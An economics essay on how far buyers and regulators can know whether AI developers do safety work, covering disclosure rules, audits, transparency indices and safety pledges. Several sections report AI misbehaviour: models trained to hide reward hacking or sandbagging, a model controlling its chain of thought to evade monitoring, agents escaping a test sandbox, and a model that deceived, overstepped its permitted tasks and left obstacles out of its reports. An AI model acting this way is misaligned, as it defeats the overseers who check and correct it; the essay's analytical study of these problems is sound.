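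If buyers believe that nobody tests, they offer 60 for any model without a test result. A developer who tests has an even chance of a good result, which it can publish to sell at 100. If the result is bad, it can stay silent and still get 60. Its average revenue is 80, so the test brings in an extra 20 and costs 10. Once buyers realise that developers publish only good results, they offer less for a model without a result. That price eventually falls to 20, and every developer has to test to avoid it. Developers then earn 60 on average, or 50 after paying for the test, so they would all be better off if no test existed.

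Now suppose an enforceable law requires anyone who runs a test to publish the result. If a developer publishes no result, buyers infer that it ran no test and pay 60 for the model. Testing would lead to a price of 100 or 20, which still averages 60, and the test costs 10, so no developer tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyses this effect. A duty to publish test results, without a duty to test, can leave buyers with less information than they would have with no rule.

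Society loses nothing from less testing if the information has no use. In the example so far, the test doesn't improve any model and only moves money from unlucky developers to lucky ones. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes such information from information that lets someone make the product more valuable. Suppose the developer can repair an unsafe model for 30, which raises its value by 80. The test then has an even chance of leading to a net gain of 50, so it is worth 25 to society.

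Under the duty to disclose, a developer who tests sells at 100 and spends an average of 15 on repairs, which leaves 85 before the cost of the test. A developer who does not test gets 60. Developers therefore test only when the test costs less than 25, which is what it is worth. Without the duty, buyers may take silence as a sign of a fault and pay only 20, so a developer would spend up to 65 on the same test. Shavell concluded that sellers who may stay silent tend to spend too much on information, and that requiring them to disclose corrects this.

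Two conditions behind this favourable result are doubtful for AI. The authorities must be able to tell whether a test took place, which is hard when an engineer can notice something odd and decide not to pursue it. The repair must also benefit the buyer. If the fault harms only third parties, the developer has no commercial reason to look for it, whatever the disclosure rule.

### When developers and the public disagree about the risk

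Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a case in which nobody knows how harmful a new model will be, and the developer and the public disagree about the odds. The developer's private information is its own belief about the risk. They assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the public, and that neither side changes its mind after learning what the other believes.

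The model has one developer, *N* households and two periods. Users pay a price equal to everything they expect to gain from the AI. Each user also causes some harm to every household, including those that do not use the AI. The developer suffers the same harm as one household, so it considers only 1/(*N* + 1) of the total harm. In the first period it can release the AI to a limited group, which the paper calls beta testing. A larger group is more likely to produce information about the harm, which everyone sees. In the second period the developer either releases the AI to the whole population or withdraws it.

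Suppose there are 99 households, the price of a licence is 60, and the public expects each licence to cause a harm of 1 to every household and to the developer. The total expected harm is 100, which exceeds the price, so nobody should sell the licence. One remedy is full liability, which charges the developer afterwards for whatever harm the households suffer. A developer who shares the public's expectation then expects to bear 100 and does not sell. But an optimistic developer, who expects a harm of only 0.4 per person, expects to bear 40 and sells, because liability has little effect on a developer who expects little harm.

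The regulator could instead set a tax in advance, using its own forecast. It would charge 99 for the harm to households and add 0.6 because the developer underestimates its own share, which brings the developer's expected cost to 100. For the final release, the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it can charge nothing if the AI is worth releasing and the full price if it is not.

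The tax fails in the first period, because the developer's belief about the risk also affects how large a trial it wants. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best number of people in the trial is:

*μ* = *κ* (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*

Here *κ* is the number of users at which a trial is certain to produce information, and *α* describes how the chance of getting information rises with the size of the trial. *Λ* is the expected benefit of the information divided by the immediate net cost of one more early user. If *N* is a million, *κ* is 10,000, *α* is one half and society's *Λ* is 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing information. A developer whose *Λ* is 0.02 would choose 10,000 users. To correct this with a tax, the regulator would have to know each developer's belief. It cannot rely on asking them, because the formula taxes optimists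 more, so developers have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers leaves some trials too large and others too small.

Trials in this model expose the public to harm, and the developer tests on too many people. This finding is compatible with the worry that developers test too little for safety problems before release. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red-teaming, in which hired experts search for vulnerabilities, as beta testing. But experts working in a closed setting put few outsiders at risk, so the result fits early public releases better than laboratory tests.

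They recommend that the regulator cap the size of the trial and, once the results are in, either permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the AI. If the cap is 2,500 users, every developer in the model chooses exactly 2,500, because even the most pessimistic one wants at least that many. The regulator never needs to know what the developer believes, and the policy gives the best possible outcome in the model.

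Mandatory testing would achieve less if it were combined with liability instead of regulatory approval. Both sides would see the same trial evidence, but a developer who remained more optimistic than the public would still release some models that the public would want withdrawn. Liability is weaker still if the developer is judgment-proof, even when it agrees with the public about the odds, whereas a regulator's refusal blocks release whether or not the developer could pay damages.

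Approval comes too late to correct the developer's earlier decisions. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the developer also chooses how innovative the AI will be, and more innovative designs carry more uncertain risks. Testing and approval still limit the harm, but the outcome is no longer fully efficient because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation. Both versions also assume that the trial produces sound evidence and that everyone can see it.

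### How much an audit can find

Researchers measure what tests can reveal by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later experiment, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), investigators who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

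Human teams are scarce, and they cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One model quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on sample conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them, by two methods, not to confess.

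The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
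| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that writes the start of many answers for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They use varied prompts from a second AI model, and without these they did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. An ordinary deployer has only the chat interface, so it would be in the same position as the investigator with the 35.5% success rate. With the right kind of access, an outsider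 could apparently learn about as much from testing the finished model as the developer could.

The developer still has a large advantage because it knows how it trained the model. None of the tools in the table showed the investigator the training data. A developer who found 40,000 documents about a bad habit in its own data would hardly need an audit. Access to the data helps much less with faults that arise by accident, since no document describes them.

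The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model acquired its fault. When the researchers planted a behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confession, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all the tools. When they planted it through sample conversations and used the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a fault in a commercial model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But they used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a more capable one might do better.

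Investigators sometimes had the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only in the tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity picked out features related to programming competitions, but the investigating agent then asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never used it. A developer can therefore have the right tool, and even the relevant result, without knowing that its model has the fault.

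Imperfect tests also reduce the reward for testing. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and an audit finds 58% of the faults without raising any false alarms. After a clean result, a model still has a 0.21/0.71, or about 30%, chance of being unsafe. Buyers would pay about 76 for the model, compared with 100 if the test were perfect. In the earlier example without a duty to disclose, the first developer to test gained 20 before the cost of the test. With this audit, it would gain only about 12. If the audit found only 22.2% of the faults, the gain would be about 4, so a test that cost 10 would not be worth running.

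### When the model recognises the test

A model's behaviour in a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for signs that a model has recognised a test as a test. They usually look for these signs in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Evidence on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, suggests that evaluation awareness is common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to *No Lab Scores Above C- on Existential Safety* (Park, 2026). This figure is second-hand, and it does not measure how often recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

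OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". Metagaming is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI stresses that it counts only the metagaming that appears in the written reasoning, so a low count could mean that the model seldom thinks about its grader or that it seldom writes such thoughts down.

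The second possibility has become harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Scores on alignment tests improved over the same period. These results are compatible, since most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But OpenAI is now less able to check what explains the better scores, and it concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

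Good scores also depend on which tests a developer thought to run. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had no such figure for Sol before the incident, although Sol presumably already had the tendency.

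Two tests of how well a model stays within its limits ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. Astra did better on the first, with a figure of zero. The second, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in a simulation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely to do so than Sol. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

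A developer in this position knows more than its customers about the tests and their results, but not much more than they do about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. If it publishes everything it knows, buyers will be better informed but may still be wrong about the model. Payments that depend on what happens in use, such as those under a warranty, do not require either side to know the model's type in advance.

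### What OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve a model it had planned to release in October. It said on 28 September that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name.

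The flaw came with an improvement customers would have welcomed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was less inclined to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A customer who tried the model on ordinary work might have noticed the persistence first and the overstepping much later, if at all.

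The case shows that a developer can learn something important about its model before the sale that customers do not know, which is the information gap that adverse selection requires. But the result was the reverse of Akerlof's, because OpenAI held back the worse product and kept selling the better one. Unlike Akerlof's seller of a lemon, who trades once with a stranger, OpenAI expects to deal with the same customers for years. It could also withhold the new model without leaving the market, since it could still offer GPT-6 Astra. The decision came during a period of unusual scrutiny, just after OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models because a different model got around a restriction on internet access during training.

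One disclosed case is not enough to tell how often developers find such flaws and release the model anyway, because those who do have little reason to announce it. Developers who never ran the test have no findings to disclose. The tests caught this flaw, but nobody knows how many others they missed, so the case is also weak evidence about their quality. OpenAI did not publish the results behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the model was or what standard the company applied.

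OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), states that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. This time OpenAI judged the remaining fault acceptable, disclosed it and sold the model, so an attentive buyer knew roughly what OpenAI knew about that fault. The card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, which leaves both OpenAI and the buyer less sure how far to trust the other scores.

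## How much of a developer's safety work can outsiders see?

Readers of a system card can learn which faults the developer found, but much less about how hard it looked. An AI developer's safety work consists of many activities, some far more visible to outsiders than others, whereas economic models usually treat effort as a single quantity. Outsiders also differ in what they can see. A buyer has the product and its documents, an outside evaluator may have special access for a limited time, and a regulator can sometimes demand information by law.

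| Safety work | What a buyer can observe | What an outside evaluator can observe | What a regulator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Whatever the developer publishes | The finished model, but seldom the data | A summary of the data, where the law requires one |
| Testing before release | Results in the system card | Its own test results, within the access the developer allows | Its own test results, if it has an agreement with the developer |
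| Security and containment | Almost nothing until something goes wrong | Whatever records the developer opens | Whatever records it has the power to demand |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in the service, and a change log if there is one | Answers from the live service | What the developer reports |
| Response to incidents | Public statements and repairs | Whether a known fault is still there | Notifications, where a law or agreement requires them |

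### Three attempts to score developers

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses: 34 on the resources that went into its main model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge the scores or add information, which raised the average by almost ten points, to 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

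The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but didn't in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

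The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge the quality of safety practices as well as their visibility. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using their own judgment about how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

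A third approach is to check whether companies did what they said they would. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The two scorers at first agreed on only 75.6% of the items, partly because the commitments were vague about what a company must do to, for instance, "advance privacy".

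All three scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The transparency index is designed to measure publication, and a company can even earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. In the study of White House commitments, a company scores zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even though it may have kept its promise. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice and must assume official company reports are truthful. IBM's results differed widely, at 95 for transparency but only 53.3% on the White House commitments.

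### Training and testing

Training is the least visible part of the work. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned on average 27% of the available points for disclosing the resources used to build their models, compared with 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. A developer that spends months removing dangerous material from its training data could give customers much the same documents as one that removes nothing. Business customers therefore tend to judge a model by its observed performance and documented behaviour, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes, and must rely more on their own tests and monitoring.

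The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find, mostly from open-source projects, and gave four a passing grade. They reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one. Small research teams had published theirs, so cost probably doesn't explain why much richer companies hadn't. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid legal liability. Both motives could apply even to a developer that had filtered its data carefully.

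Companies that sell mainly to other businesses are much more open. Stanford CRFM reports that the four such companies in its index earned about five times as many points for disclosing resources as the other nine. Business customers may ask harder questions, or these companies may use data that is easier to describe without legal risk. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that declined to take part argued that this kind of openness does not suit such firms.

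Testing before release is more visible, at least in its results. All 16 companies in the White House study had published something about what their models could do. Wan and colleagues found that companies run and disclose many evaluations, but often in too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has seen the questions can score well without the ability or disposition the test is meant to measure.

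Outsiders can learn little about a developer's safety work from a good test result unless they know how the test was done. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000. A developer who tests it in 100 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, while one who tests it in 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. If neither sees any, both can truthfully report no failures, and a buyer who doesn't know the number of conversations can't tell which developer did more work.

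Outsiders can test the model themselves or audit the developer's own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute scores the two separately and finds that audits are very rare. Its reviewers said that Anthropic had "no independent audit" of its evaluations and that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. External testing is more common, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish. None of the nine companies had tested the model that the institute examined in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm.

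External testing can also come late. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. It was the only company to explain how the timing of external testing related to internal use. Testing at that stage can still protect customers, but any harm from internal use may already have happened.

### Security and containment

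Developers also need to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Customers have almost no way to judge this protection. The Future of Life Institute does not score how much companies spend on it, because companies rarely disclose the amount. Wang and colleagues searched for evidence of three items: security practices, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two items each. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the companies' scores.

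Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, since a full description could help a thief. But each of the three items was satisfied by at least one company's public documents. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described restricted environments for research. Other companies could presumably publish as much without giving attackers useful details.

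OpenAI's containment, which is meant to keep a model under test away from systems it should not reach, failed in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The safety index published that month ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested for a broad range of risks and used varied outside testers. The index used evidence collected before the incident, and none of its six risk assessment indicators covered how securely a company ran its tests. An indicator on controlling models during internal use was part of the existential safety section, where OpenAI received a D+.

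The two grades are compatible, because a company can test thoroughly and contain its tests badly. A developer that tests for more dangerous abilities also needs stronger containment, so more effort on testing makes neglecting containment more harmful. Hugging Face was a third party, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay to protect it.

Outsiders learned of the incident because the agents reached another company's systems. If the agents had escaped from the test but stayed inside OpenAI's network, only OpenAI might have known. The number of publicly known escapes therefore depends on how often containment fails, how far the agents get and what developers disclose. A company with no publicly known incidents may have strong containment, or it may fail to detect escapes or choose not to disclose them.

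### Monitoring, incidents and cheaper substitutes

After the sale, a developer has to find out how people misuse the model and where it fails. One method is a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report faults. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence of bounties. Companies scored 34.4% on average, and eight scored zero. Silence about bounties is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a bounty works only if people know about it.

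Public records contain more about harm than about how developers respond to it. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security. The rise could reflect wider use of AI, better reporting, or less careful developers. To judge how companies respond, the Future of Life Institute relied on public reports and lawsuits. It notes, for example, that the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, an unproven claim that safety effort fell after release. In another case, an Alibaba Cloud agent acted without permission, and reviewers credited the company with addressing the incident properly.

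A provider can also save money after the sale by running a cheaper model than the one it advertised. It might use a smaller model for some requests, or store the model's weights less precisely (quantization), which makes each answer cheaper to produce. The customer sees only the answers. The transparency index covers whether a company publishes a change log and discloses the quantization of the model it serves, but a truthful disclosure does not prove what the company is running on a particular day.

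A customer can test statistically for substitution by comparing the service with a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and the cheaper one 76%. For an 80% chance of detecting the substitute, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the customer needs about 650 questions. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only a quarter of requests, chosen at random, the average falls only to 79%, and the customer needs about 10,000 questions.

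Changes in safety can be harder to detect because dangerous answers are rare. If the substitute gives a dangerous answer in two of every 1,000 conversations instead of one, the customer would need about 9,000 conversations for a similar test. Comparing scores on ordinary questions would not help if the two models were equally capable. A provider that recognised the test questions could also send them to the safer model.

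Customers can usually obtain a trusted copy of a model only if the developer has released the weights. With a closed model, they can compare today's answers with earlier ones, but they can't tell from a difference whether the provider has cut costs, repaired a fault, or changed the instructions that accompany every request. They still have to ask the provider for the reason. A change log helps more in this case, because customers can check whether it lists the change.

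### How far a published promise binds

A developer can publish a promise about work that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic did this in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

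On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a change from committing to pause unilaterally to committing to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Unlike a warranty, the policy offered those people no compensation if Anthropic changed its commitments.

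The original pledge could influence Anthropic's decisions only through the harm Anthropic would suffer by breaking it. Suppose a developer that breaks such a pledge suffers a loss of 30 through lost trust, while pausing means a loss of 10 if its rivals also pause and 50 if they carry on. The developer will keep the pledge in the first case and break it in the second, so a policy that makes pausing depend on competitors may describe its likely conduct more honestly. But if the developer would lose only 20 by pausing alone, the old pledge would have held even if rivals carried on. The new policy removes the penalty that would have made the developer pause.

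The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old policy, they needed to know whether Anthropic's protections were adequate for its own model. If the decision also depends on competitors, they need to know about other companies' protections, which are mostly hidden too.

The revised policy gives outsiders better information about Anthropic's work in some ways, but it weakens the company's promise to act on that information. Version 3.0 provides for published risk reports and sets rules for external review and reviewers' access. Anthropic strengthened these arrangements in April 2026 by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

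The policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals, and by April Anthropic had declared two complete. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and the other was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can see that Anthropic announced this work, but not whether the projects are well staffed or the report is any good. A developer that wanted credit for little effort would prefer goals of this kind, but so might a developer whose most useful work has to stay confidential.

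Anthropic's changelog lists four further versions of the policy between April and July 2026. A customer who signed a one-year contract in March would have seen all four within five months. Customers can tell from the changelog when the policy has changed, but they can learn little from it about whether Anthropic's safety work has changed too.

Other developers have made similar changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. The institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, because it was the most detailed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode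 before governments have replaced it. There is strong evidence that companies have weakened their promises, but it does not directly show that they are doing less safety work.

### Does low visibility prove low effort?

When a developer publishes nothing about a safety task, what outsiders can infer depends on how likely it would have been to publish if it had done the task. Suppose half of all developers do the task, and the rest never claim to. If 90% of those that do it publish evidence, a silent developer has only a 9% chance of having done it. If only 20% publish, the chance is 44%, not much lower than 50%. Bug bounties are closer to the first case, because a company has good reason to announce one, while the protection of model weights is closer to the second.

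When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance, some found little to evaluate. Others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A lack of complaints could mean that staff are free to speak or that they are too frightened to.

Visible work can also give too favourable an impression. Wang and colleagues gave companies 92.2% for their commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but many earned full marks because they made no such models. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through a partnership with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

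There is also evidence that developers do costly safety work and disclose unwelcome results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, suspended the training of its most capable models and disclosed a remaining fault in GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that cared only about looking safe would have been less likely to take these steps, since a pause costs money and a bad result may put off customers. But all three came after the Hugging Face incident, when journalists and governments were watching OpenAI closely, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaves without that scrutiny.

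Reputation seems to have some influence on how much developers disclose. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five came in the middle of the transparency index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That would explain why they publish similar amounts, even if the safety work they do differs greatly.

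Moral hazard implies that developers will most neglect the safety work that outsiders see least, such as filtering training data and containing tests. The indices cannot show whether this happens, because a low score in those areas could come from poor work or from good work that nobody published.

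## How can buyers tell a safe model from an unsafe one?

A buyer choosing between finished models needs to know which ones are safe. The work behind each model matters to that choice only as evidence of its safety. Signalling, disclosure, certification and screening can each help buyers find out whether a model is safe.

### Signals that an unsafe developer would not copy

An employer can see how much education a job applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can reveal productivity even if it does not make anyone more productive. This works only if education takes more money, time or effort for less productive people.

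In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. A level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to workers with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers will not study if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will reach *y*\* if it is below 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

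Signalling can be wasteful. Suppose each group makes up half the workforce and *y*\* is 1.5. The more productive workers earn 2, spend 0.75 on education and keep 1.25, while the others earn 1. If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average of 1.5, so both groups would be better off.

Spence adds that a signal may be informative about one ability and not another, because its cost may be linked to only one of them. A developer with a capable model can easily get a high score on a difficult coding test. The score is a good signal of coding ability, but an unsafe model may earn it as easily as a safe one.

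The same condition applies to signals of safety. Suppose, as before, that buyers pay 100 for a model they believe is safe and 20 for one they believe is unsafe. A signal distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones if it costs the developer of a safe model less than 80 and the developer of an unsafe one more than 80.

Published safety results often fail this test. Publishing a good result costs almost nothing, so it helps buyers only if an unsafe model would have difficulty getting one. In the best set-up that Sheshadri and colleagues tried, the investigator missed the planted fault in 42% of runs. If an evaluation with that miss rate costs 10, and a developer can repeat it in private until the result is clean, an unsafe model needs about 2.4 independent attempts on average, so its developer spends about 24 to gain 80. Buyers who understand this will not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

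Delaying a release is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the developer of an unsafe model would lose about as much in sales as the developer of a safe one. If a delay cost either developer 15 and led buyers to pay 80 more, both would wait. Delay becomes informative only if the model meanwhile goes through something that is riskier for unsafe models, such as outside testing or a limited trial. Developers also delay for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, buyers learned something about the company's standards, but only indirectly about the models it continued to sell.

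Giving outsiders free access to test the model comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because the developer of an unsafe model has more to lose from what they may find. Suppose outsiders find the fault 58% of the time. An unsafe developer who opens its model to them has a 42% chance of gaining 80 undetected, worth about 34 on average. To deter it, discovery must cost it at least 58 in lost customers or repairs. If outsiders find only 22.2% of faults, as in the hardest group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, discovery must cost about 280.

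Giving testers access to a model is a much weaker signal of safety if the developer chooses the testers or can stop them from publishing. The signal also depends on the developer knowing whether its model is safe, as the workers in Spence's "Job Market Signaling" know their own productivity. A developer who is unaware of a fault will offer access as readily as one whose model is safe.

Spence deliberately left out sellers who return to the market often enough to build a reputation for honest signals. AI developers do return, so the risk of losing later sales can deter false claims, but only if buyers eventually discover that the claims were false. A warranty can also be a signal, since it costs the seller more if the product fails more often.

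### Why silence does not give unsafe models away

If developers can prove how good their models are, even those with mediocre models may have to do so. Suppose equal numbers of models are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers, and proof is free. If nobody offers proof, buyers pay the average of 60. Developers with models worth 80 or 100 gain by proving it. The average of the remaining models falls to 40, so developers with models worth 60 prove it too. The average then falls to 30, and developers with models worth 40 follow. Only the models worth 20 are left, so buyers can infer that a model without proof is worth 20.

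Economists call this process unravelling. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with deriving it separately in 1981. If unravelling worked fully in AI, developers would disclose without a law requiring it. But the companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed only about 41% of what the researchers asked for.

Unravelling requires developers to prove their claims. If they can claim any grade without proof, they will all say their models are worth 100, and buyers will go back to paying 60. A developer can prove how its model scored on a particular test, but no test result proves that the model lacks harmful dispositions that would show up in untested situations.

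It also stalls when developers have innocent reasons for silence. An AI developer may not have run the test, or may keep a result secret because publishing it would help attackers. Suppose half of all models are safe, and 40% of developers, whether their model is safe or unsafe, have no proof either way. Of the rest, those with safe models publish their proof and those with unsafe models stay silent. A silent developer then has a 2 in 7 chance of having a safe model, so buyers pay about 43. An unsafe model whose developer hides the proof sells for 43 instead of 20. A safe model without proof also sells for 43, and if it costs 70 to supply, its developer withdraws it. Adverse selection therefore continues among the models without proof, even though every developer who can prove its model safe has done so.

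Buyers must also draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Zhang, Li and Bao cite work by Fishman and Hagerty showing that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers do not understand what is disclosed, and that mandatory disclosure can then help. They also cite Board's finding that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

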